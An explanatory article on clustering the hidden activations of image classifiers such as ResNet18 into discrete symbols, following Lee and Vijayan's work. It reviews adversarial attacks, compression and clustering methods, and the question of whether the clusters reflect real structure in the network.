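# Clustering the hidden activations of image classifiers into discrete symbols, for interpretation and for defence against adversarial perturbations

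## Image classifiers, hidden layers and adversarial perturbations

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label such as "tiger" or "fire engine". Most current ones are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of arithmetic with millions of constants that are adjusted during training on labelled examples. The intermediate numbers in this calculation are called hidden activations, and they have no obvious meaning to a human reader. Some researchers therefore group similar patterns of activations and describe each picture by a short list of the groups it falls into, which they call symbols. They hope the list will help explain why a network produced a particular label and help protect the network against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to a picture that an attacker computes to make the classifier err.

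An early related method, *TreeView* (2016), groups the neurons of a layer by how similarly they respond across the training images. The longest line of work starts with Jung H. Lee's *Library network, a possible path to explainable neural networks* (2019), which stores the activation patterns of hidden layers and matches new images against them. Lee then wrote three papers with the neuroscientist Sujith Vijayan. *Analysis of functional neural codes of deep learning models* (2022) compares the hidden codes of different layers. *Searching for Internal Symbols Underlying Deep Learning* (2024) introduces the symbols, and *Two out of Three (ToT)* (2025) uses them as a tie-breaker in a system that may decline to answer.

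### From pixels to class scores

A neural network is a composition of simpler functions, called layers. Serban, Poll and Visser (*Adversarial Examples*, 2018) write a three-layer network as f(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), where x is the image. The last layer, f₃, is the output layer, and f₁ and f₂ are hidden layers.

Most layers in a convolutional network slide small filters across their input. A filter is a grid of weights, often 3 by 3. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products, so a filter whose weights suit vertical edges produces large numbers wherever the picture has a vertical edge. The results form a two-dimensional grid called the filter's feature map. A layer has many filters, also known as channels, and therefore many feature maps. Filters in the next layer take all of those maps as input, so they can respond to combinations, such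 as edges that meet in a corner. Filters in later layers may respond to an ear or a wheel.

ResNet18, a small and popular network, appears throughout this literature. Researchers usually train it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the network's design. Two opening layers shrink the grid, and four blocks of layers follow. At the start of each block after the first, the height and width halve and the number of channels doubles. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the sizes are as follows.

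| Stage | Size of each grid | Number of grids | Numbers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input picture | 224 × 224 | 3 (red, green, blue) | 150,528 |
| Block 1 | 56 × 56 | 64 | 200,704 |
| Block 2 | 28 × 28 | 128 | 100,352 |
| Block 3 | 14 × 14 | 256 | 50,176 |
| Block 4 | 7 × 7 | 512 | 25,088 |

Average pooling follows the fourth block. Pooling replaces a region of a feature map with a single number, its maximum or its mean, and treats each map separately. Here the region is the whole map, so 512 maps become 512 means. The output layer then computes 1,000 weighted sums of those means, one score per class. Finally, softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive values that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The class with the highest value is the network's answer.

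Layers near the pixels are called early or shallow, and those near the output are called late or deep. Earlier studies, cited by Lee and Vijayan (2022), found simple features in the early layers and more complex ones in the late layers, some of which people can recognise. The penultimate layer is the last stage before the output layer. In ResNet18 this is the fourth block or, strictly, the 512 averages taken from it, but Lee and Vijayan use the word for feature maps that still have a spatial layout. The penultimate layer gets the most attention here because information about the class should be nearly explicit by that stage.

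### Small changes that overturn the answer

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of a successful adversarial perturbation. Given an image x with correct class y and a set of permitted changes, a change δ from that set is successful if the classifier's top-scoring class for x + δ is no longer y. The permitted changes should be small enough that a human viewer would still label the image y.

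The most common measure of a perturbation's size is the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value in the image. A limit on this norm restricts how far each pixel value may move, but any number of pixels may change. Other norms count the altered pixels or measure the straight-line distance between the two images. In their 2024 and 2025 papers, Lee and Vijayan set the limit at 0.03 on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 0.03, which is slightly under 8/255, comes to 7.65 steps. A pixel value of 120 could therefore end up anywhere from about 112 to 128, a change most people would not notice.

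*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that such small changes can turn one class into another mostly because their effects add up. Suppose a class score were a weighted sum of the 150,528 input values, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who knows the weights could raise each value that has a positive weight by 0.03 and lower each of the others by 0.03. Every change would raise the score, by a total of 0.03 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 45. If the attacker instead chose at random whether to raise or lower each value, the changes would nearly cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.12.

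The contrast between aimed and random changes also holds for real networks, which are more complex than plain weighted sums. Lee and Vijayan attacked ResNet18 on 500 ImageNet pictures, changing each pixel by at most 1/255, one step of the pixel scale. The network's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 3.6%, but it stayed at 77.8% under random noise of comparable size.

That experiment used projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard: it changes the image in many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and after every step pulls the result back inside the permitted limit. In symbols,

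x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L) ],

where L is the error (the loss), ∇L its rate of change with respect to each pixel value, α the step size and Π the pulling back.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, each run only on the images that the earlier ones failed to get misclassified. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, the third searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth makes random changes and keeps those that help. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because PGD alone can fail for technical reasons, such as a badly chosen step size or gradients so small that they are rounded to zero, which makes a classifier look more robust than it is. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published defences, and nearly all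 did worse than originally reported.

PGD needs white-box access, which means the attacker knows the whole network, including its parameters, and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can only submit images and observe the answers. An attacker with white-box access to a classifier may not know about a defence added later. An attack that also takes the defence into account is called an adaptive attack.

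Researchers usually measure a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly whatever permitted change the attacker makes. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 pictures right and an attack overturns 60 of those, its robust accuracy against that attack is 30%. A better attack might overturn more, and nobody can check every permitted change for networks of realistic size, so a figure from any particular attack is an upper bound on the true one. Even well-regarded attacks can give noticeably different figures. For a wide variant of ResNet50, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports 69.6% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures, 48.4% under PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

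Those figures are for a limit of 4/255, which Croce and colleagues set for ImageNet in their public ranking of defences. They used 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose pictures are much smaller. Lee and Vijayan's 0.03 is therefore nearly double the customary limit for photographs of this kind. As a guide to what is currently achievable, the attack-resistant ImageNet classifiers in *VanillaBench* (2026) keep between 26% and 64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, but their accuracy on ordinary pictures is lower as a result. Any add-on that took little compute and seemed to do much better at twice the limit would need careful checking.

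### Unfamiliar inputs, and how to score a detector

Image classifiers can also fail without an attacker. Machine learning normally assumes that the images a classifier is used on come from the same distribution as its training images. An out-of-distribution input breaks that assumption, for instance because it belongs to none of the classes. Lee gives the example of a network trained only on handwritten digits. Given a letter, the network still answers with a digit, because its output layer has no other options. Lee suggests that adversarial images are also a kind of out-of-distribution input, so one detector might catch both.

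A detector of this sort usually computes a score for each input and raises an alarm when the score falls below a chosen threshold. Researchers often compare detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not depend on the threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen normal input scores higher than a randomly chosen abnormal one. Suppose three normal images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three attacked images score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The normal image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a value of 1 means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

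A detector with a good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. If only one image in a thousand is adversarial and the detector flags 5% of normal images, it will raise about 50 false alarms for each adversarial image.

### Sorting numbers into clusters

Turning activations into symbols requires a way to group them without knowing the groups in advance. The standard method is k-means clustering. The user picks the number of clusters, k, and k starting points, called centres. The algorithm assigns each data point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes.

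For example, k-means can cluster the values 1, 2, 9, 10 and 11 with k = 2 and starting centres at 1 and 2. In the first round, only the value 1 is nearest to the first centre. The other four values go to the second centre, which moves to their mean, 8. The value 2 is now closer to the first centre, so it switches clusters. The centres move to 1.5 and 10, and after that nothing changes. Replacing each value with its cluster number gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 2. A new value of 8 would also become a 2.

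The same procedure applies to hidden activations, which are lists of hundreds of numbers rather than single values. Lee and Vijayan use it with k = 1,000 in their 2025 paper. It returns k clusters from any data with enough distinct points, even data with no natural groups, so getting clusters is not evidence that the network contains them. Whether a small change moves a point into another cluster depends on where the point lies relative to the border between clusters. In the toy example the border is at 5.75, so moving a value from 5.7 to 5.8 changes its cluster number, but moving one from 9 to 8 does not.

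### The proposal and its two claims

Lee and Vijayan (2024) assume that a hidden activation pattern H is a symbol plus a remainder, H = S + ε, and that a network has far fewer symbols than possible patterns. If so, replacing each pattern with its nearest cluster centre discards mostly noise. They take nine patterns per object from the fourth block of ResNet18, one from each position in a 3-by-3 grid, with 512 numbers in each pattern. Compression and clustering reduce these 4,608 numbers to nine cluster numbers, each between 1 and 1,000. Lee and Vijayan then count how often each cluster number occurs with each class in the training images. From these counts, they can infer a new image's probable class from its nine cluster numbers, without using the network's output layer.

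Researchers use this list to trace how a network reaches its decision and to detect attacks. Lee's 2019 abstract already claimed both uses, which need to be judged separately. The transparency claim is that the list helps a person understand why the network gave its answer. The robustness claim is that the list makes it harder for a small perturbation to do damage, either because the list reveals that something is wrong or because it still points to the right class.

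The symbols could help with defence without helping with interpretation, or the reverse. A list such as 417, 12, 880 may mean nothing to anyone and still indicate "tiger" after an attack has changed the classifier's output to "bookcase". Lee and Vijayan say that their symbols need not be recognisable to humans. Conversely, a symbol that clearly stood for stripes would help people understand the classifier but might disappear as soon as an attacker altered the pixels.

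The robustness claim also has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that the symbols can help detect an attack, which only requires them to disagree with the network's output afterwards, even if both are wrong. The stronger version is that they can help correct the output, which requires them to still indicate the correct class. Both versions fail if an attacker can push the symbols and the output to the same wrong class. Only testing with attacks can show which case holds, and the strength of the attack matters at least as much as the resulting accuracy. Transparency needs different tests, such as whether changing a symbol changes the decision, or whether people who have the list of symbols predict the network's mistakes better than people who don't.

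## How feature maps are compressed and clustered

The fourth block of ResNet18 turns a photograph into 25,088 numbers, and two photographs almost never produce the same ones. Grouping these activation patterns requires deciding which parts to record, when two patterns count as similar, and how many groups to allow. These choices differ between Lee's library network of 2019, the self-organising map of 2022 and the symbols of 2024, so "cluster" means something different in each.

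Lee and Vijayan give a reason to expect hidden activations to form groups. If a network gave every training image its own internal code, a new image would produce a code not linked to any class, and the network's prediction would be no better than chance. Since networks classify new images well, Lee and Vijayan conclude that many inputs must share a code. The argument does show that many activation patterns must lead to the same class, but those patterns could vary continuously without forming separate groups.

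### A library of stored patterns

Lee starts from the whole activation pattern of a layer: every position in every feature map, strung together into one long vector f. The library divides f by its length ‖f‖ (the square root of the sum of its squared components) and compares the result with each stored pattern w_i:

h_i = Σ_j w_ij · f_j / ‖f‖

The stored patterns also have length 1, so h_i is the cosine similarity between the new pattern and a stored one. It is 1 if the two are proportional and 0 if they are at right angles. If the highest similarity fell below a threshold θ, Lee added the new pattern to the library, and otherwise left the library unchanged. Lee processed all the training images this way and built a separate library for each layer.

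The similarity threshold θ sets the library's size. Suppose a layer has only two activations, so that a pattern of length 1 is an arrow in a plane, described by its angle. Five images arrive in turn, with arrows at 0, 20, 50, 65 and 90 degrees, and θ = 0.90. The library always stores the first arrow. It does not store the arrow at 20 degrees, which is similar enough to the first (cos 20° = 0.94). The arrow at 50 degrees has a similarity of only 0.64 to the first, so it becomes the second entry. The arrow at 65 degrees is similar enough to the second entry (0.97) and is not stored, but the arrow at 90 degrees is not (0.77) and becomes the third entry.

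| Threshold θ | Arrows stored | Library size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0°, 65° | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0°, 50°, 90° | 3 |
| 0.95 | 0°, 20°, 50°, 90° | 4 |
| 0.97 | all five | 5 |

The library also depends on the order of the images, so shuffling the same training set can produce a different library. If the arrow at 50 degrees came first and θ were 0.60, it would cover the other four and the library would have a single entry. Unlike k-means centres, stored entries never move, so each entry is one particular image's pattern.

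In Lee's ideal case, a layer's patterns are nearly identical within each class and very different between classes, so the library would need only ten entries for the ten handwritten digits. With a threshold close to 1, the library would store nearly all of the 60,000 training images. Real layers lie between these extremes, and no single threshold suits them all. For ResNet44, a classifier of small colour pictures, Lee used values from 0.18 to 0.34 in the first convolutional layer and from 0.80 to 0.94 in the last. An entry covers everything within about 80 degrees of it at 0.18, but only what lies within 20 degrees at 0.94, so entries in the first layer stand for much looser groups than those in the last.

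To connect the entries to classes, Lee ran through the training images a second time and computed a weight between each entry n and each class m:

W_mn = Σ_k g(h_n) · O_m, with g(x) = exp(−(1 − x)/0.01)

The sum runs over the training images k. O_m is +1 for the class that the network chose for the image and −1 for every other class. The function g is very steep, so it maps a similarity of 0.99 to 0.37 but one of 0.95 to only 0.007. For a new image, Lee took the most similar entries (three for the digits, eight for ResNet44), multiplied their weights by their similarities and added up the results for each class. In layers where most similarities are far below 0.95, an entry's weights depend almost entirely on the training image that created it, so the procedure is close to a vote among the most similar stored images.

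The library discards only the overall strength of the activations, since doubling a pattern doesn't change its direction. It keeps all the spatial detail, so if a feature moves by one cell, it activates a different component of f, and the similarity can drop even though the object is the same. Storing full patterns also takes a lot of memory. For the fourth block of ResNet18, a library of 10,000 entries would hold about 250 million numbers. Lee suggested sampling only some of the hidden neurons in future, to keep libraries small for larger datasets.

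### A map of 400 units

The self-organising map fixes the number of groups in advance. Lee and Vijayan shortened the patterns before training it. Their first version, in 2022, kept only the mean of each feature map. The 2023 revision describes each map by its maximum, mean, standard deviation and centre of mass (the average position of the activity). Lee and Vijayan count these as four numbers per channel, although a position in a two-dimensional grid normally takes two coordinates, which would make five. At four per channel, the codes for ResNet18's four blocks have 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 components.

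This summary discards much more detail in the early blocks. It reduces each 56-by-56 map in the first block, which has 3,136 values, to four numbers, whereas each map in the fourth block has only 49 values to begin with. Averages over thousands of positions tend to make different photographs look alike, so part of any contrast between early and late layers may come from the summary rather than the network. Lee and Vijayan concede that their rule may not capture all the information in the feature maps, but they chose it to save computing time.

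Compression removes some differences between feature maps completely. For example, one 7-by-7 map might have two active cells, at the left and right ends of the middle row, and another might have two equally active cells at the top and bottom of the middle column. Both have the same maximum, mean, standard deviation and centre of mass, so the code doesn't distinguish the horizontal arrangement from the vertical one.

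The map itself is a grid of units, 20 by 20 in the main setting. Each unit holds a list of weights as long as the codes. Training presents one image's code x at a time and looks for the unit u with the most similar weights, measured by cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity). This is the best matching unit. The algorithm then moves its weights, and those of the units around it, a little towards x:

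W_v(new) = W_v(old) + α · β · (x − W_v(old)), with β = exp(−D² / 2σ²)

Here v is any unit on the grid, α is the learning rate and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Both α and σ shrink during training. As printed, Lee and Vijayan's formula defines D as the distance between the image's code and the winning unit's weights. That distance doesn't depend on v, so every unit would move by the same fraction and they would all drift towards the same average. However, they write that neighbouring units move by different degrees, which fits the usual definition of D as the distance on the grid between v and the winner. The adjustments also shrink with distance from the winner in *Reconstruction of ARNT PAS-B Unfolding Pathways by Steered Molecular Dynamics*, a study of protein unfolding that uses the same algorithm.

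The 2022 version started with α = 0.01 and σ = 5, so the winner first moves 1% of the way towards the new code, a unit five steps away moves 0.61% and a unit ten steps away moves 0.14%. Each image therefore changes a large part of the map at first. As σ shrinks, the updates become more local and nearby units can specialise in slightly different patterns. In the resulting map, neighbouring units have similar weights.

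Lee and Vijayan's grid wraps around, so the leftmost column borders the rightmost and the top row borders the bottom. Two units in the same row are therefore at most ten steps apart. *Examining Genetic Variants Associated with FOXP1 Syndrome through Molecular Dynamics* also uses a wrap-around map, because this gives every unit the same number of neighbours and leaves no edges to distort the map.

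Lee and Vijayan trained a separate map for each layer on 50,000 ImageNet images, an average of 125 per unit. Each map has 400 units, fewer than ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a unit cannot stand for only one class. A class can still have its own region or its own mixture of units, and in the revision Lee and Vijayan record the ten best matching units for each image. They can then measure how far an image has moved on the map after an attack. Plain cluster numbers don't provide such a distance, because cluster 212 is no closer to cluster 213 than to cluster 900.

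### Nine codes from one object

Both earlier methods describe the whole picture, so a photograph of a lion on a riverbank gives a mixture of lion, grass and water. In 2024, Lee and Vijayan instead took their nine codes from the object alone, because they assumed that a symbol belongs to a limited area of the picture and that many channels encode it jointly.

Lee and Vijayan take their pictures from Mixed_13, a subset of ImageNet. *Creating a custom dataset by superclassing ImageNet*, by the makers of the robustness software library, defines the subset by thirteen broad groups: dogs, birds, insects, furniture, fish, monkeys, cars, cats, trucks, fruit, fungi, boats and computers. Lee and Vijayan use six ImageNet classes from each group, 78 in all, though their printed list leaves out the boats. The cats are cougar, lynx, leopard, snow leopard, jaguar and lion, and the dogs are all toy breeds,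 such as the Chihuahua and the Pekinese. The subset therefore includes both easy, coarse distinctions, such as between a dog and a truck, and harder, fine ones, such as between a Maltese and a Shih-Tzu.

They drew 200 training images at random from each class and kept those that the classifier labelled correctly. Lee and Vijayan (2023), in *Having Second Thoughts?*, had already described a way to find the object. A segmentation model draws a box around the object the classifier predicted, and the method accepts the box only if the classifier assigns the same label to its contents.

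Leaving out the background loses some information. When Lee and Vijayan gave ResNet18 only the box, it kept 85% of the accuracy it had on full images, and with the central 49% of the box's pixels it kept 79%, so most of the useful evidence lies within the object. To produce the symbols, the classifier still processes the full photograph, and the method then selects the matching part of the feature maps. This removes the background's positions, but the background still influences the remaining activations, because an activation in the fourth block depends on pixels far outside its own patch.

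Clustering needs codes of equal length, but boxes vary in size. Region-of-interest pooling, a method from object detection, solves this. It lays a 3-by-3 grid over the box's part of each feature map and keeps one number, usually the maximum, from each of the nine cells. In the fourth block of ResNet18, one position on the 7-by-7 map corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels of the photograph. A box of 160 by 128 pixels therefore covers 5 by 4 positions, which pooling reduces to 3 by 3. A box of 64 by 64 pixels covers only 2 by 2 positions, so the nine cells must share four original numbers and their codes overlap.

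For each of the nine locations, Lee and Vijayan combine the values of all 512 channels into one vector, which describes everything the block detected in that part of the object. The earlier blocks have fewer channels, so their vectors are shorter.

Many vectors consist mostly of low values, and a clustering algorithm would group these vectors into its most prominent cluster. Lee and Vijayan therefore remove every vector whose components are all below the layer's mean activation. If the mean were 0.5, they would drop (0.1, 0.4, 0.2) but keep (0.1, 0.9, 0.0). One channel out of 512 at or above the mean is enough to keep a vector. Because some vectors are removed, an object can end up with fewer than nine symbols.

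### From 512 dimensions to three

Lee and Vijayan shorten each vector from 512 numbers to three using UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection), which McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) introduced. UMAP links nearby data points in a network, then arranges the points in a space with fewer dimensions, where it tries to keep linked points close together.

The first stage finds the k nearest neighbours of each point and gives every link a weight between 0 and 1:

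w(i, j) = exp( −max(0, d(i, j) − ρ_i) / s_i )

Here d(i, j) is the distance between points i and j, and ρ_i is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, so the link to that neighbour gets the full weight of 1. The algorithm chooses the scale s_i for each point so that the weights of its k links add up to log₂ k.

Suppose k is 3 and a point has neighbours at distances 2, 3 and 5. The weights must add up to log₂ 3, or about 1.58, and are 1, 0.48 and 0.11. A second point in an emptier region has neighbours at 20, 30 and 50. Its scale is ten times as large, so it gets the same three weights. By design, UMAP preserves which points are neighbours but discards how far apart they were. A cluster of nearly identical vectors and a widely spread group of dissimilar ones can therefore look equally compact in its output.

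UMAP scales distances separately for each point, so the link between two points may have two different weights, a and b. UMAP combines them into a single weight, a + b − ab, so 0.5 and 0.2 become 0.6.

In the second stage, the algorithm gives each point a position in the new space, here with three coordinates, and then adjusts these positions step by step. Links pull their endpoints together in proportion to their weights, while randomly sampled points push each other apart. The forces weaken over time until the arrangement settles. Formally, UMAP computes a similarity v for every pair of points in the new space, which falls from 1 towards 0 as their distance grows, and tries to minimise

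Σ [ w · log(w/v) + (1 − w) · log((1 − w)/(1 − v)) ].

The first term is large when strongly linked points lie far apart, and the second when unlinked points lie close together.

Lee and Vijayan set k to 50 and the minimum distance, which controls how tightly points may pack together, to 0.1. McInnes and colleagues regard the minimum distance as mainly affecting appearance. The choice of k has more effect. Small values preserve fine detail but can make random noise look like structure, while large values show the broad layout but average out anything smaller than the neighbourhood. Lee and Vijayan also chose three output dimensions, though UMAP allows any number.

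### How many clusters?

Nobody knows in advance how many symbols a layer has, so Lee and Vijayan used X-means, an extension of k-means that searches for a suitable number of clusters itself (Pelleg and Moore, *X-Means*, 2000). It starts with a few clusters, runs k-means and then tries to split each centre in two. It compares the original centre with the two new ones and keeps whichever scores better on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), as Schmidberger, Ware and Hall explain in *XMeans*. The Python package that Lee and Vijayan used, pyclustering, repeats this until no split helps or the number of clusters reaches a limit set by the user.

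The criterion rewards a good fit and penalises complexity. In the package's source code, which Debian's *xmeans.py* reproduces, the formula is

BIC = L − ½ · p · ln N,

where L is the log-likelihood (a measure of how well the clusters fit the data), p the number of free parameters and N the number of points. Splitting a cluster in three dimensions adds roughly four parameters: three coordinates for the extra centre and one for the share of points that belong to it. For a cluster of 140 points, the penalty grows by ½ × 4 × ln 140, or about 9.9, so the split must raise L by more than that. If the split improves the fit by 0.1 per point, the total gain is 14 and the algorithm accepts it. With the same gain per point in a cluster of 50, the total is 5 against a penalty of 7.8, and the cluster stays whole. The more data a researcher collects, the more clusters X-means will tend to find.

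Lee and Vijayan set the limit at 1,000 clusters. In ResNet18, X-means stopped at 960 clusters in the first block and 940 in the second, but it reached the limit in the third and fourth. It also reached the limit in the last layer they analysed in each of three other popular classifiers (ResNet50, VGG19 and DenseNet121). For these layers, the count of 1,000 reflects the limit, and X-means might have kept splitting without it. Lee and Vijayan saw no need for a higher limit because many of the symbols could be merged anyway.

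### One photograph from start to finish

Suppose ResNet18 has correctly labelled a photograph of a lion, and the segmentation model has drawn a box of 160 by 128 pixels around the animal. The calculation in the fourth block is as follows.

| Step | Result | Numbers left |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the fourth block | 512 maps of 7 × 7 | 25,088 |
| Select the box | 512 maps of 5 × 4 | 10,240 |
| Pool the region of interest | 512 maps of 3 × 3 | 4,608 |
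| Regroup by location | 9 vectors of 512 components | 4,608 |
| Apply UMAP | 9 points with 3 coordinates | 27 |
| Find the nearest cluster centre | 9 indices | 9 |

The nine indices might be 212, 212, 87, 640, 212, 87, 5, 931 and 640. Repeats are normal, because neighbouring parts of a lion can produce similar vectors. Each index identifies a functional cluster, a group of vectors that Lee and Vijayan assume play the same role in the network's decisions. The numbers are arbitrary. UMAP and the clustering both involve random choices, so a second run on the same images would number the clusters differently and probably change some of their borders.

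The indices also carry little information about where in the object a pattern occurred. Vectors from all nine locations are clustered together, so a patch of mane can receive the symbol 212 at the top left of one lion and at the bottom right of another. This makes the symbols less sensitive to position than Lee's library. The table of symbol counts per class, which Lee and Vijayan call the correlation map, does not record location either.

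Each of the nine indices has 1,000 possible values, so there are 10²⁷ possible lists, and each list carries about 90 bits of information. The 4,608 pooled activations take up 147,456 bits when stored at the usual 32 bits each. Identifying one of 78 classes requires fewer than seven bits, so the list could in principle preserve far more information than the class alone.

### How much data stands behind a symbol

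The 78 classes have 200 images each, or 15,600 in total. If each image gave exactly one region and nine usable vectors, there would be 140,400 vectors to cluster, or about 140 for each of the 1,000 clusters. That figure is a reasonable guide, though the real total differs because Lee and Vijayan leave out misclassified images and quiet vectors, and because the segmentation model finds no region in some images and several in others.

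The 140 or so vectors in an average cluster might represent only a few dozen photographs, because vectors come in groups of nine from the same object. Each class contributes up to 1,800 vectors, and there are about 13 clusters per class. If the clusters had nothing to do with the classes, an average cluster would contain about two vectors from each of the 78 classes. Four lion vectors in a cluster could therefore easily be chance, while 60 would clearly make it a lion cluster.

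UMAP's setting of 50 neighbours is also large at this scale, because it is more than a third of the size of an average cluster. According to McInnes and colleagues, UMAP loses features of the data that are smaller than this neighbourhood, so a distinctive pattern that occurs in only 20 or 30 vectors may never get its own symbol.

In 2025, Lee and Vijayan altered the procedure by standardising the vectors before UMAP (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation) and replacing X-means with ordinary k-means. They fixed the number of clusters at 1,000, which X-means had already reached for the fourth block of ResNet18. They made a larger change to the treatment of new images. Training images still went through the segmentation step, but Lee and Vijayan pooled the whole of each test image to 3 by 3, because they could not use the true label to find the object and the boxes found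 in attacked images were highly inaccurate. The clusters therefore come from objects alone, while the nine vectors of a new image may come largely from its background. A lion that fills one corner of a photograph might determine only one or two of the photograph's nine symbols.

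## Whether the clusters exist in the network

Suppose 140,000 points fill a cube evenly. K-means, set to find 1,000 clusters, will divide the cube into 1,000 cells of about 140 points each, which is roughly the number of vectors Lee and Vijayan have per symbol. Each new point then gets a cell number, just as it would if the data formed 1,000 separate clumps.

The cell numbers could even predict classes. If all the dogs lay in the left half of the cube and all the trucks in the right, nearly every cell would contain only dogs or only trucks. So when symbols predict a class well, vectors from the same class lie near each other, but they need not form clumps.

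Whether the activations form clumps or a continuous cloud matters for the claims about both robustness and transparency. If the clustering algorithm divided a continuous cloud into small cubes, 49% of the points would lie within a tenth of a cube's width of a border, and a small push could give many of them a different symbol. Borders between clumps run through nearly empty space, so few points are at risk. Clumps are produced by the network, but the borders in a continuous cloud depend on the algorithm and its random starting points, so asking why a patch of fur got symbol 212 rather than 640 might reveal nothing about the network. Lee and Vijayan assume that each activation pattern is one of a limited number of symbols plus some noise, which describes clumps.

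### Evidence that activations gather by class

Late in training, the features that enter the output layer do form tight groups, one per class. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) gave this effect its name. It appears when a network makes almost no errors on its training images but training continues. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) lists four parts of it:

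- Features from the same class converge on their mean, so the variation within a class nearly vanishes.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and equally far apart in angle. With three classes the angle is 120 degrees, and with 1,000 it is just over 90.
- The output layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network's decision becomes equivalent to picking the nearest class mean.

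Complete collapse would leave one point per class. Lee and Vijayan's images come from 78 classes, so there would be 78 points rather than 1,000, and the symbols would only restate the class. (It is a coincidence that ImageNet also has 1,000 classes.) However, neural collapse concerns training images and the average over all positions in an image. Two patches of a lion can have quite different vectors even if the averages for all lions agree, so each class could still have several real symbols for its parts.

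*Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers* (2022) extends the definitions to earlier layers. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks from Clustering Effect Perspective*, measured something similar in ResNet18 networks they had trained to resist attacks on small images. For each layer, they averaged the activations of each class's training images and assigned every test image to the nearest average. The share of correct assignments rose with depth until it was comparable to the network's accuracy. They call this the clustering effect.

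This test uses the class labels and doesn't require gaps between groups of points. Suppose points lie evenly along a line from 0 to 10, with class A below 5 and class B above. The class means are 2.5 and 7.5, and the nearest mean gives the right class for every point, even though the line has no gaps.

Lee and Vijayan's self-organising map learns without labels, which makes its results more informative. They found that images of the same class usually activate nearby units, and that these units are closer together in deep layers than in shallow ones. The same was true of images not used to train the map. They write that they would reject their hypothesis of shared internal codes if the codes were not grouped. But a self-organising map places similar codes on nearby units even when the data are continuous, so it is hard to see what result would have led them to reject it. They also found that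 some units are the best match more often than others, which suggests uneven density, but without a comparison with ungrouped data, it is unclear how much unevenness to expect.

### A direct search for separate groups

In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) looked for groups without choosing their number or compressing the activations first. For 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 classes, they estimated the density of activations around each photograph's position in a layer. A density peak is a point that is denser than all its neighbours. The method merges two peaks unless there is a statistically reliable dip in density between them, so points spread evenly through a cube should not produce 1,000 peaks.

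They applied the method to ResNet152, a much deeper relative of ResNet18 that also has four blocks.

| Position in ResNet152 | Density peaks |
|---|---|
| Input pixels | Two large ones, roughly light and dark pictures |
| End of block 2 (layer 34) | One |
| Layer 97 | Two large ones, mainly animals and artefacts |
| End of block 3 (layer 142) | The same two, with 97% of the images |
| Layer 148 | Many, including insects, birds, ships and buildings |
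| Layer 152 | About one per class |

Most of the change occurs in the last block. The share of an image's 30 nearest neighbours that belong to its own class rises from 10% at layer 142 to 72% near the output. Doimo and colleagues found a similar late rise in other ResNets and in VGG networks.

This is the best evidence that an image classifier's activations form real groups, but it also limits where to expect them. Lee and Vijayan used X-means and found 992 clusters in the second block of ResNet50, whereas Doimo and colleagues found a single peak at the corresponding stage of ResNet152. The comparison is loose, because Doimo and colleagues analysed whole photographs while Lee and Vijayan analysed patches of objects, which might form separate groups. Still, the X-means result alone doesn't show that the early layers contain hundreds of natural groups.

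### Why the count of 1,000 says little

Lee and Vijayan ran X-means on four layers of four networks, with an upper limit of 1,000 clusters.

| Layer | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | VGG19 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 960 | 967 | 837 | 895 |
| 2 | 940 | 992 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Ten of the sixteen counts equal the limit, including all eight for the third and fourth layers. Lee and Vijayan also tried other numbers of clusters. Symbols from the fourth layer predicted the correct class for 78.2% of the test regions with 500 clusters and 81.9% with 2,500. The average cluster shrinks from about 280 vectors to 56, yet accuracy rises by less than four percentage points. This is consistent with the layer having at most a few hundred real groups, which the algorithm then subdivided, but also with it having no separate groups,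 in which case adding clusters only divided the vectors more finely.

Lee and Vijayan chose not to raise the limit because many symbols could be merged, but this also counts against the figure of 1,000. If merging two clusters loses nothing, they were already a single functional cluster. The number of functional clusters would be the number left after merging, which could be far below 1,000.

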